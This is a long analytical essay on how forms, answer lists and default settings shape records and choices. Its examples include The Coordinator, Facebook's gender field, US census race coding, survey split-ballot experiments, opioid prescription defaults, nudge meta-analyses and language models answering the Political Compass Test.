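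Winograd raised Suchman's central question in that earlier article when he discussed a pharmacy that automates its prescriptions and asked who declares the distinctions built into the forms. He warned that systems often fail because they lock in a set of distinctions and give users no way to change them. A hospital database, for example, might offer a fixed list of diets, including no-salt and diabetic. If doctors start prescribing low-cholesterol versions, the hospital needs a second version of every diet on the list. Adding a high-potassium option doubles the list again, so two diets become four and then eight. Storing each feature of a diet separately would solve the problem, but the original designer had no reason to foresee the need. Winograd's simplest remedy was a "Notes" field for ordinary language.

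The remaining dispute was over whose purposes the categories should serve. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, wrote that the politics of categories depends on who defines them and who has to live under them. She objected to the premise that some people know better than others which categories are good for them. Winograd wanted coordination to be "effective", but an organisation contains groups with different interests and has no single measure of effectiveness. In her view, The Coordinator's designers had adopted managers' ideas of what was wrong with offices and presented them as universal.

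The Norwegian hospital case supports her point about conflicting interests. The nurses kept their own file, the Kardex, of patients' diagnoses and care plans. Merging it with other records might have saved copying, but Kaasbøll reported that the nurses valued it as their answer to the doctors' records and as part of their struggle for recognition as a profession. Winograd himself listed this among the matters his approach tended to overlook.

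### The 1995 commentaries and reports from users

The journal followed the exchange with twelve commentaries, which Suchman summarised in her 1995 response. Harper complained that she had not studied anyone using The Coordinator. Suchman agreed that she had relied on the designers' writings, but argued that what designers say about their products is open to criticism too. Orlikowski argued that categories can either constrain or enable people, and that only research on a particular system, its setting and its users can establish which. Curtis predicted that people would judge such programs by their performance, not their politics. Suchman replied that deciding what counts as good performance is itself political.

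Several commentators tried to make the disagreement more precise. Lynch separated the claim that The Coordinator reveals a structure already present in all cooperation from the claim that it supplies a standard to which people can be held. This distinction is useful because a firm could adopt the standard successfully even if the theory of language behind it were wrong. Randall argued that categories have no political force of their own, and asked whether missionaries who banned native names had done harm through the new names or through the ban. Suchman answered that they had done harm through both. She described herself as "deeply undecided" about how far an object's design structures what people do with it, a question also disputed by the philosophers who argued about Moses' bridges.

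In *Do Winograd and Flores have politics?*, Bogen (1995) redirected the question in Suchman's title to the program's designers. According to Suchman, he pointed out that "discipline" can mean either punishment by an authority or a practice that a group adopts for itself, and that Foucault's followers leave the word ambiguous. Suchman wanted to keep both meanings. She cared about whether the order came from outside the group or from within it.

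Reports of how people used the program were brief and mixed. Suchman cited field studies by Johnson and colleagues (1986) and by Bullen and Bennett (1990), which indicated that users took up some features, ignored others and improvised. She noted that this could mean that the design had failed or that users had failed to comply. It could also mean that The Coordinator succeeded because people could adapt it, and that its success owed little to the theory behind it. Winograd and Flores had reported that people managing large software projects said the program greatly improved their productivity.

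The evidence makes a good case for how the program caused resentment. The program could track commitments only if users labelled them, but labelling removed a useful kind of vagueness, and some users resented the loss. The designers themselves described each of these steps, even though they had a product to sell and reason to play down its faults. Winograd's examples also suggest that users are likely to resist labels when their work was previously informal, but this evidence is weaker because a manufacturing division and a research laboratory differ in many other ways.

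The case cannot show how common such resistance is. Winograd did not say how many people used the program in either workplace or what proportion avoided the labels. Scholars also wrote about The Coordinator because it was influential and unusually explicit about its theory. An estimate would require records from many workplaces, chosen without regard to whether their software had caused an argument.

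### Grammar of action and capture

Philip Agre, one of the 1995 commentators, developed a more general account of what happens when an organisation reshapes an activity so that a computer can record it. His *Surveillance and capture* contrasts two models of privacy. The familiar *surveillance* model uses images of Big Brother and has its roots in the history of secret police forces. In the *capture* model, people reorganise their activities so that computers can track them as they happen. Ben can promise the sales figures only by selecting the promise from a menu, so the program records it without anyone having to spy on him.

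Capture depends on a *grammar of action*, the fixed set of acts, and permitted sequences of them, into which a system divides an activity. The conversation for action is an example. "Request, promise, report completion, declare satisfied" is a valid sequence. "Request, promise, decline" is not, so if Ben changes his mind he has to cancel. Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divided capture into five stages and illustrated most of them with a library:

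- *Analysis.* An analyst breaks the activity down into things, such as books and borrowers, and acts, such as checking a book out or declaring it missing.
- *Articulation.* The analyst writes a grammar that generates every permitted sequence of those acts.
- *Imposition.* The institution induces people to act in ways that fit the grammar. A library might install a theft detector and a guard at the door, so that nobody can leave with a book without checking it out.
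- *Instrumentation.* Staff put bar codes on the books and scan them at each loan.
- *Elaboration.* As records build up, the institution finds other uses for them, such as marketing, giving advice, or evaluating performance.

In The Coordinator, imposition and instrumentation happened together, because the acts in the grammar were the program's own commands. Agre's account explains how keeping records can lead to control even if nobody intended it, which answers Winograd's protest that he had no authoritarian motives. It also treats resistance as a drawback that designers can expect. The more structure a system imposes, the more it can do with the results, but the more work it creates for the people who supply the data. They may object, slow down or use the system superficially. For instance, a program that records engineers' reasons for their design decisions can require so much detail that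 it delays the design work.

This trade-off would explain Winograd's contrasting results. Staff who handled engineering change orders presumably filled in forms before the software arrived, so the labels added little to their work. The researchers had been free to write to each other as they pleased, so the whole system of labels was new to them.

Designers can try to avoid imposing a grammar by having the computer infer what people want from how they behave. Agre describes a public display that used a camera to watch the heads of passers-by and treated a glance at the screen as interest in the current topic. Mistakes did little harm. But once people realised that their head movements affected the display, they wanted clearer cues about which movements did what so that they could control it, which amounted to asking for a list of commands. Agre expected the same to happen wherever a system's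 inferences had real consequences, as in a tool for running meetings that had to detect when the meeting had begun.

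## What records of gender and race forms show

Unlike The Coordinator, most forms come with no published explanation of their categories, so researchers have to piece one together from old screens, database queries, public records and interviews. Questions about gender and race are good subjects for this work because many people answer them and some object to the options.

### Facebook's gender field

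Rena Bivens's *Programming violence under a progressive surface* (2016) describes how Facebook handled gender over its first ten years. When the site opened in 2004, nobody had to state a gender to join. Users could pick "male" or "female" on their profile page or leave the field blank, so the database used three values: 1 for female, 2 for male and 0 for undefined. The blanks later became a problem for the company, which tried several times to remove users who had not chosen either option. It also added a compulsory gender field with two options to the sign-up page.

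In February 2014 Facebook expanded its profile menu from 2 gender options to 58 by adding a "custom" setting, with choices including agender, genderqueer and transgender. Anyone who used the new setting also had to choose "he", "she" or "they" as a pronoun. Bivens queried Facebook's data with the Graph API Explorer, a tool for software developers, and found that the gender it returned depended only on the pronoun. It returned "female" for a user who had picked "gender questioning" and "she", and no gender for a user who had picked "they".

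Bivens takes this result to be the gender that the database stored. But Facebook must have stored the chosen label somewhere too, since profile pages displayed it. The queries are better evidence that Facebook kept a binary version of gender alongside the label and supplied the binary version to outside software. On either reading, the menu and the schema embodied different assumptions, since the menu allowed for dozens of genders and the schema only for two and a missing value.

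The sign-up page also stayed binary, so new users had to choose male or female before they could reach the longer menu. Facebook's terms prohibited false personal information, so, as Bivens points out, anyone who was neither male nor female had to break the terms to join.

Bivens attributes the design partly to money, because advertisers wanted data about real people. Facebook stressed "authentic identity" in its 2012 prospectus for investors. This is good evidence that the company cared about real identities, but it does not explain why programmers converted pronouns into two genders. They may just have needed the new setting to work with older software built for the old values. Some critics also worried that the more detailed menu, with its 56 options, would produce a more detailed record of people who already face discrimination and violence.

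In *Baking Gender Into Social Media Design*, Bivens and Haimson (2016) extended the comparison to the ten most popular English-language platforms. They recorded themselves opening an account on each one as a new user and creating an advertisement as a new advertiser. The users' menus varied widely. Facebook, Google+ and Pinterest offered custom genders, while Twitter and LinkedIn had no gender field. A company without a gender field can still guess a person's gender from their first name or the accounts they follow. An investigator studying a platform's assumptions about gender therefore needs to see the advertiser's menu as well as the user's.

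### Who decides what a state form asks

Bivens had to infer Facebook's reasons from outside the company, but the law professor Ari Waldman asked form designers about theirs for *Opening the Gender Box* (2024). Waldman sent 138 public records requests to the health, labour and motor vehicle departments of 45 US states and the District of Columbia, and interviewed 76 civil servants by telephone or email. Laws often require a department to record sex or gender but rarely specify the wording, options or codes, which civil servants usually choose.

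Waldman found that some pressures could lead the designers either to change a form or to keep it, such as the process for approving changes, the people they talked to, their attitude to experts, and their dependence on other agencies. Other pressures nearly always led them to keep the existing form, namely a wish to stay out of politics, habit, the demand for simple reports, and software.

The approval process alone could determine whether a form changed. In North Dakota, a physician in the disease control section asked how to get forms to record both sex at birth and current gender identity, and "was told to just do it". At least four forms changed as a result. In New York's labour department, a similar proposal would have gone to a committee for months and then through several rounds of comments.

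Many of the designers Waldman reached had not chosen the options on their own forms, which came from elsewhere:

- *An older form.* South Carolina's report on serious injuries at camp swimming pools includes a gender box. The department's representative had "no idea why", and assumed that the question was on the original form and that nobody had reconsidered it since. An employee of New Jersey's motor vehicle department said that staff reuse old forms and "change the date".
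- *A vendor's software.* Utah bought a system for processing claims to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, under a contract worth $187 million. Staff discussed rewording the gender question on their paper forms, but the discussion "ended quickly" because the system accepted only two answers. Wyoming's forms had the same limit for the same reason.
- *Another department.* Wisconsin's course for people who carry out breath tests had to ask applicants whether they were male or female. The course needed to create a Wisconsin driving licence number for students from other states, and the licensing division accepted only those two answers.

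A change in the law can also expose an assumption that nobody had thought of as a design choice. According to New America's *When Binary Code Won't Accommodate Nonbinary People*, most American databases once allowed marriages only between a man and a woman. When same-sex marriage became legal, programmers had to redesign them, a job they nicknamed "Y2gay".

Prejudice explained some of the forms in Waldman's study. Three interviewees were openly hostile to advice from medical experts or transgender people, but far more thought the question needed no expertise, including an Ohio official who called it "kind of obvious".

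A menu can reflect the assumptions of an earlier author, a legislature or a software company, and its current designer may not share or even know about them. This makes it hard to apply van de Poel and Kroes's account, which depends on what the designers intended. For example, nobody Waldman reached could say what the gender box on the swimming pool form was for.

The study is better at identifying these pressures than at ranking them. Of the 138 requests, 59 produced neither documents nor the name of anyone to interview, and the officials who did reply may have been unusually interested in the subject. Waldman does not estimate how many forms each pressure affected. The interviews also did not include the members of the public who fill in the forms.

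### Residual categories

When an update did force civil servants to change the gender question, some just added a catch-all option. One told Waldman that they "keep it simple, add an 'other' or an 'unknown'". Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star explained in their book *Sorting Things Out* (1999) why working classifications so often end up with such an option. An ideal classification would follow consistent principles, with categories that never overlap and a place for every case, but they argued that no classification in real use meets this standard. One of their main examples was the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors and statisticians use to code illnesses and causes of death. It includes codes for diseases "not elsewhere classified" because patients have conditions that it does not list.

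A residual code lets a clerk finish the record but groups unrelated cases together. Bowker and Star also observed that people stop noticing a classification once their forms, software and routines depend on it, although each category still favours one point of view over others. Waldman's interviewees who found the gender question obvious fit this description.

Disease reporting in Washington State shows how a residual category can arise. The state sends its case reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and the answers become numbers, such as 1 for male and 2 for female. A consultant at the state health department told Waldman that this coding made it hard to let patients describe themselves. Staff tried to include "Other" because it only added a 3 to the federal agency's analysis. A 3 could stand for a nonbinary patient, an intersex patient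 or someone who disliked the first two answers, so an epidemiologist could not tell from the codes whether a disease affected these groups differently.

### The census race question

In the US census, the residual category, "some other race," became one of the most common answers. Of the 62.1 million Latinos counted in 2020, 26.2 million appeared under that category alone, according to Axios' *The multiracial identity revolution among U.S. Latinos* (2021). The census asked about Hispanic origin and race separately, and the race question had no Hispanic option. Jensen and Jones note in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity* that every census since 1790 has included a race question, and that the question has been different every time.

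The change in 2020 had a dramatic effect on the count of multiracial people, who rose from 2.9 per cent of the population in 2010 to 10.2 per cent. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, argue that this boom was largely a statistical illusion. For the first time, the form asked people who ticked "White" or "Black" to write in their origins as well. The Census Bureau then processed the answers with a new algorithm:

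1. A respondent ticks "White" and nothing else, and writes "Argentina" on the line for origins.
2. The software reads up to six origins and looks up the race that the bureau's code list gives for each.
3. The list does not treat Latin American origins as white, so the software assigns Argentina to "some other race".
4. The bureau counts the respondent as white and "some other race", and therefore as multiracial.

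The algorithm classified African origins as black, so a white immigrant who wrote "South Africa" was counted as both white and black. Someone who ticked only "White" but listed Cherokee among several origins was counted as white and American Indian. The bureau had relied on people to identify their own race since 1970, and in 1994 it described its racial data as "self-classification". Starr and Pao argue that the algorithm departed from this principle by equating people's family origins with their own sense of identity.

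Starr and Pao's evidence that the new method caused most of the rise is indirect but strong. The multiracial count grew by almost 700 per cent among people aged 65 and over and by less among younger groups, whereas more multiracial births or new attitudes should have produced the largest increase among the young. They also compared the 2019 and 2021 rounds of the American Community Survey, a large annual survey that adopted the new method in between. The number of Hispanic people counted as white alone fell by about two thirds, while the number counted as white and "some other race" grew roughly eightfold.

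Hispanic people account for about 70 per cent of the national increase in the multiracial population, and they are the group most likely to be affected by the rule about Latin American origins. According to WMDT's *Multiracial boom reflects US racial, ethnic complexity*, the multiracial population grew from 9 million to 33.8 million over the decade, but only from 5.9 million to 13.5 million when Hispanics are excluded.

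The Census Bureau has not published what the 2020 multiracial count would have been under its old method, so nobody outside the bureau can calculate exactly how much of the increase came from the new one. The bureau told Axios that changes in Latinos' racial distribution were "largely due to" improvements in its questions, processing and coding. But Rachel Marks, the head of its racial statistics branch, could not say what share of the multiracial increase came from the new method, the Las Vegas Sun (2021) reported.

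The multiracial share was 3.4 per cent in the 2019 American Community Survey. If the survey measured the same thing as the census, a crude estimate is that 6.8 percentage points of the decade's 7.3-point increase appeared in a single year. Ventura and Flores (2025), in *The 'Rise' of Multiracials?*, followed people born in the same years through successive rounds of the survey. They found real growth in the multiracial population but concluded that changes in data processing produced most of the increase.

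Starr and Pao want the bureau to return to counting people by the boxes they tick. That would stop the software from reclassifying people, but their answers would still depend on the options offered. In 2015 the bureau tested a single question that listed Hispanic alongside the races. About 70 per cent of Hispanic respondents chose Hispanic alone, and 19 per cent chose white alone, compared with about half when the questions were separate. The proportion of all respondents who chose "some other race", alone or with another answer, fell from 10.2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Many of the Latinos who had ticked "White" on the older form were evidently choosing the nearest available answer. Correcting the algorithm would therefore not produce a count of white Hispanics that is independent of how the question is asked.

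### The federal standard since 2024

The US government had planned to ask about race and Hispanic origin in a single question. Federal agencies follow a standard called Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, issued in 1977 and revised in 1997 and 2024. The 2024 version combines the two questions and adds a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin.

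The 1997 standard counted Middle Eastern and North African people as white, which makes it hard to say how many live in the United States. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian (2026) gives estimates for 2024 that range from 3.1 million to 5.2 million, depending on whether researchers go by ancestry, race or other characteristics.

The 2024 revision is still officially in force, but the government has postponed it and partly abandoned it. In September 2025, OMB (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to submit their plans for adopting it and extended the final compliance deadline, which is now 28 September 2029 according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. In December, an official confirmed that the administration was considering not using the new categories, as New Hampshire Public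 Radio (2025) reported. In March 2026, OMB (2026) postponed the deadline for the plans by another year. In May, the Census Bureau announced that the American Community Survey would use the 1997 standard. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) quotes someone who worked on the revision and could see only a political reason for the reversal.

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a rule that would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and calls race an "immaterial" characteristic. Market researchers object in the Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) that this would be the first census since 1790 without such data. The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026)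 counted 149,928 public comments by the time the consultation closed on 2 November. The bureau must send Congress the list of census topics by 1 April 2027.

Both sides accept that the choice of categories has political consequences. Supporters of the 2024 standard want data that can reveal discrimination. Its opponents at the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, call it an apparatus "for classifying citizens by race". Removing the question from the census would not be neutral, because the government could no longer use the census to show how a policy affects different racial groups.

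### Changes in the form and changes in people

The census total for a group can change because people are born, die or move to the country, or because some start to describe themselves differently, perhaps after a DNA test. It can also change because the bureau alters the question, the instructions or the coding. A rise in the total does not show how much each of these contributed. Any count of Facebook users with a custom gender would have the same problem, since growth after 2014 could come from people who had always wanted the option or from people who had only recently begun to see themselves that way.

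When researchers follow the same individuals, births, deaths and migration cannot explain changes in the answers. In *Ethnoracial Transformations?*, Anders, Campbell and colleagues (2025) linked the 2010 census answers of about 22.9 million adults to their answers in the American Community Survey between 2010 and 2019, and found that 6.9 per cent had different answers. Answers did not always match even for people recorded on both forms in 2010. Few of these people can have rethought their identity within a year, so part of the difference probably comes from the forms or from different household members filling them in.

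Anders and colleagues also linked the 2010 census to the 2020 survey, which used the new question and coding. Among the people they could link, the number counted as Hispanic and multiracial was forty times higher in 2020. About 80 per cent of these people had been counted as Hispanic and white in 2010. Births and immigration cannot explain the increase, because everyone in the sample was already an adult in the 2010 census. Anders and colleagues attribute it to the questionnaire and how the bureau processed the answers, although a change of identity on that scale is possible in principle.

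Even linked records leave some doubt about whether the form changed people's answers, because people were also getting older and public debate about race continued. An experiment could remove that doubt, and researchers have run such experiments on gender questions. The Census Bureau planned one on race questions for the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, according to The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on the Current Population Survey and SPD15* (2025). From November 2025, the bureau was to collect some answers under the 2024 standard and measure how they differed from answers under the 1997 standard.

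## Experiments on answer lists and default settings

Survey researchers use *split-ballot experiments* to test whether an answer list changes how people respond. They randomly assign people to different versions of the same question. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their answers must come from the version they saw.

### Open and closed questions

An *open question* lets people answer in their own words, while a *closed question* gives them a list to choose from. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser of the University of Michigan revived a line of split-ballot research that had lapsed since the 1940s. *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (Schuman and Presser 1977) used national random samples to test decisions every questionnaire writer has to make, such as whether to list the answers and whether to offer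 a middle option. Earlier experimenters had looked almost entirely at overall percentages, but Schuman and Presser also looked at differences between groups. A middle option mainly changed the overall percentages, but the choice between an open and a closed question could also change how strongly people's opinions appeared to be related to their education. If a list affects some groups more than others, a researcher cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

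Pew Research Center's *High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama* (2008), a report on that year's US presidential election, contains a clear example of both effects. Pew, an American polling organisation, interviewed 1,500 voters by telephone between 6 and 9 November and asked which issue had mattered most to their vote. Some heard a list of five issues taken from the national exit poll: the economy, the war in Iraq, health care, terrorism and energy policy. A separate sample heard the same question without a list. According to Pew's *Writing Survey Questions*, interviewers read the issues in random order, and voters who heard them could still name something else.

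| Answer | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy, all voters | 58% | 35% |
| The economy, Obama voters | 68% | 50% |
| The economy, McCain voters | 46% | 18% |
| Energy policy | 6% | under 0.5% |
| An issue not on the list | 8% | 43% |

The economy came first with or without the list, but the list changed the size of the economy's lead and the comparison between parties. Obama voters were 22 percentage points more likely than McCain voters to choose the economy with the list, and 32 points more likely without it. Without the list, more McCain voters mentioned taxes or the redistribution of income (8 per cent) than the war in Iraq (3 per cent) or health care (2 per cent), but the list did not include taxes or redistribution.

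### Why so few people left the list

Pew's interviewers accepted unlisted answers, yet hardly anyone who heard the list gave one. Allowing voters to name another issue encourages them to do so much less than asking them to name one. A voter who hears "the economy" can recognise it as a good enough answer and stop thinking, but to say "abortion" they have to remember it unprompted and then depart from the list. Some voters may also have taken the five issues as a sign of the kind of answer Pew wanted.

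Part of the shift may have come from people describing the same concern more broadly, since a voter who would otherwise have said "taxes" could reasonably choose "the economy". That does not explain the result for energy policy, which almost nobody mentioned unless an interviewer listed it. Nor does it account for voters concerned with moral values, abortion or gay marriage, who made up 7 per cent of the sample that heard no list, because none of the five listed issues describes their concern. Pew could not say how much of the shift came from each cause, because each voter answered only one version.

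Counting how many people pick "other" can make an incomplete menu look nearly complete. Only 8 per cent of voters given Pew's list went outside it, but 43 per cent of those asked the open question gave a first answer that was not on it.

The wording of a single option can matter as much as the presence of a list. In January 2002 Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy. Domestic policy won by 52 per cent to 34. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", domestic policy lost by 33 per cent to 52. More people chose the war on terrorism than foreign policy, although the war was only one part of foreign policy. This question is closer to a request than the one about the 2008 election, because it was about what people wanted the president to do.

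These results don't show that open answers are the true ones. A voter may care about energy but not think of it during a phone call. In a passage from their later book quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, Schuman and Presser warned that the phrasing of an open question can also restrict answers, and they found no strong evidence that open questions were better. Schaeffer and Presser similarly note that experiments show checklists and open questions produce different results, but often don't show which is best or what "best" would mean.

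More people skip open questions than closed ones, both online and by telephone, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. Some scholars suspected that open questions partly measure how articulate people are. But Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answered them, and that the few who did not seemed uninterested in the subject rather than unable to reply. Researchers still have to sort the answers into a list of categories that respondents do not see, as Pew did when it counted moral values, abortion and gay marriage together.

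### Default quantities in prescribing software

Unlike a survey answer, a prescription has consequences for a patient. When a doctor in an American hospital prescribes opioid painkillers, the software often fills in a default number of tablets, which the doctor can change.

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, tested a lower default at 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in the Bronx, New York. They randomly assigned whole sites so that doctors working together would mostly see the same setting. At half the sites, the software began filling in 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions. The other sites kept their old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank. The trial ran from June 2016 to June 2018 and covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients.

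At the sites with the new default, prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3 to 54.1 per cent of the total, an increase of 15.8 percentage points. The share also rose at the other sites, from 28.4 to 36.0 per cent, because prescribing was changing anyway. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves 8.2 points. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated that the new default raised the share by 7.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.1 to 9.2. Nearly half the prescriptions at those sites still exceeded the default.

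The effect on the average prescription is less certain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 2.1 tablets, but the unadjusted averages fell by 21 per cent at the sites with the new default and by 23 per cent at the others, so this result depends on the statistical model. A minority of very large prescriptions raised the averages well above the typical quantity.

The lower default may also have left some patients with too little medicine. Repeat prescriptions and hospital visits over the next 30 days did not differ significantly overall. But in an exploratory analysis, Bachhuber and colleagues compared the default's effect on patients who received stronger opioids, which US law controls more tightly, with its effect on those who received weaker ones. The effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 percentage points higher in the stronger-opioid group, and the effect on emergency visits was 1.7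 points higher. They suggest that some of these patients may have come back because of untreated pain, but they could not check because they had no measure of pain and no record of care outside their own medical centre.

Lowering a default does not always lower the amount people choose. Bachhuber and colleagues report that, in a randomised study of emergency departments by Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues (2020), prescribers given a default of 10 tablets prescribed more on average than those given a default of 12. Perhaps doctors replace a number that looks too low with their own but accept a slightly higher one.

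*Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average opioid prescription at a San Francisco emergency department fell from 14 tablets to 12 after the department lowered the default from 20 to 12. Staff had evidently been overriding the old default often, since their average was already six tablets below it. The department told staff about the change by email and at meetings, which did not stop prescriptions from falling and may have caused some of the fall.

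In March 2018 a hospital in Memphis removed the default of 20 tablets for the opioid it prescribed most, so prescribers had to choose a number. The median prescription fell from 20 tablets to 12 and the average from 18.2 to 15.4 (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026, *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*). Emergency staff and senior surgeons cut their prescriptions by roughly five or six tablets, while junior surgeons hardly changed theirs. The San Francisco and Memphis studies each compared one hospital before and after the change, without a control group. In the Bronx, about half of the before-and-after difference would have happened without the new default, so the other two hospitals' figures may be similarly inflated.

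### Default effects in general

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared opt-out, in which an option applied unless people declined it, with opt-in. The average effect was 0.68 in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives a similar average of 0.58 from 14 results, though with a wide confidence interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

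The effects varied widely around these averages. Of the 58 results that Jachimowicz and colleagues collected, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions and smaller ones on environmental decisions. They also had larger effects when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A doctor who reads "10 tablets" as the hospital's advice may come to think that 10 is the right number, so a default can change what people want as well as save them typing.

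Averages of published studies can also be too high, because researchers and journals tend to publish successful experiments more often than failed ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this *publication bias* and found, if anything, a shortage of studies with large effects. They advised caution because their test is unreliable when results vary as much as these did.

The dispute over publication bias grew in 2022 and extended to the broader category of *nudges*, which change how people encounter a choice but leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues had pooled 447 effects and reported an average *d* of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data and got 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also rejected Mertens and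 colleagues' conclusion.

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", is too strong for defaults. They separately analysed nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults and other techniques. The corrected average effect was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the data fitted an effect about as well as no effect. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if there was an average effect as if there was none.

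Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a more basic objection to both corrections, that individual nudges can have an effect even if the average is near zero. The corrected models imply that true effects vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.5, and assume that they follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91 per cent of the reported effects are positive, this assumption implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired.

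This is a good reason to distrust the near-zero average, but Replication Index's next argument is weaker. It averages only the positive half of each model's bell curve, gets 0.26 and 0.44, and concludes that the positive effects survive correction. The positive half of any bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.4 even if half of all nudges backfire. A designer who adds a default does not know beforehand which half it will fall into.

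Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averages across such different interventions are meaningless, with or without correction. One result in the Mertens data, from a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days, has a *d* of 3.08. Replication Index explains that everyone who finished the main course received the same maximum score, so individual variation was very small and *d* was very large. Calories for the whole meal gave a *d* of about 0.8. Neither figure helps to predict how many employees would leave "plane" selected on a travel form.

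Later reviews have not found a reliable way to predict which nudges will work. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, most of them of low quality. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero, and no feature of the setting consistently explained the successes. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* found that nudges aimed at clinicians multiplied the odds of a conversation about a patient's wishes by about four on average. But the estimated effect in a new study ranged from a cut of nearly two thirds in those odds to a 47-fold increase, and none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

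*Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that disclosing a nudge does not change how susceptible people are to it, which fits the San Francisco result, but that susceptibility depends on whether they already wanted the option. If that holds for menus, a default will mostly affect people who would have been content with the preset option anyway, and will seldom reverse a firm preference.

### How people judge gender forms

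A list can also put people off making a request at all. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms*, asked 350 people to judge five ways of asking for their gender:

1. a choice between "male" and "female"
2. a choice among "male", "female" and "other"
3. a choice among "male", "female" and "something else", with a text box for the last
4. a text box alone
5. seven checkboxes, including "non-binary", "intersex" and "other", from which people could pick several.

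The researchers randomly assigned each participant to imagine visiting a doctor, joining a social media site or joining a dating app. Each then saw all five forms and rated how inclusive and comfortable each form was and whether it misrepresented their gender. The sample included 212 non-binary people and 138 men and women, whom the researchers call binary participants.

Binary and non-binary participants both rated the two-option form least inclusive and the text box most inclusive. Non-binary participants rated the first three forms as less comfortable and less accurate than binary participants did, in all three situations. Adding a residual category did not solve the problem, as one participant called "something else" dehumanising and another complained that such options put every other gender into a single group. Non-binary participants also found the checkboxes significantly less accurate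 than binary participants did on the dating app. Some transgender men and women wanted to control when they disclosed that they were transgender, and one said that this made seeing a doctor feel safer.

The participants also said whether they would fill in each form if they had to do so to see a doctor. Thirteen of the 63 non-binary participants (20.6 per cent) said they would not fill in the two-option form. With so few people, the exact percentage means little, but fewer than 10 per cent refused any of the other four forms. Fewer than 5 per cent of binary participants refused any form at all. If people really behaved this way, the clinic could not see the form's effect in its records, because the patients who refused it would not be in them.

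People who say they would walk away from an imaginary doctor may not do so when they are ill. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that real forms might produce different results, and that people hostile to transgender or non-binary people probably chose not to take part. They recruited through social media, including groups for transgender people, so the percentages do not describe the general public. The forms also differed in several ways at once. The text box, for instance, removed both the list and the word "other", so the ratings cannot show which change made people prefer it.

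### Answer lists given to language models

Researchers also use questionnaires to measure the political opinions that language models express. Many use the Political Compass Test, which places a respondent on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. The test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and permits only the responses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". A model therefore cannot answer that it depends or that it takes no side. Pew avoids agree-or-disagree questions where it can, because some people tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out.

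In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models expressed different opinions when forced to pick from a list of answers than when they answered freely. They chose the Political Compass Test partly because, like most other sets of questions about models' values, it used multiple choice. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the result is more a warning about the method than a description of current systems.

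Researchers still use fixed lists, partly to save computing. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used the Political Compass Test to study how models' answers change when they adopt different personas. It acknowledges that a fixed choice misses much of what an open answer would contain, but the experiment involved millions of responses, and generating longer ones would have taken too much computing. The paper also cites a 2024 finding by Rozado that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires. This makes it less likely that one oddly worded test produced the lean. It is weaker evidence about the effect of lists, because the questionnaires could all share the same distortion if the others also supply the answers.

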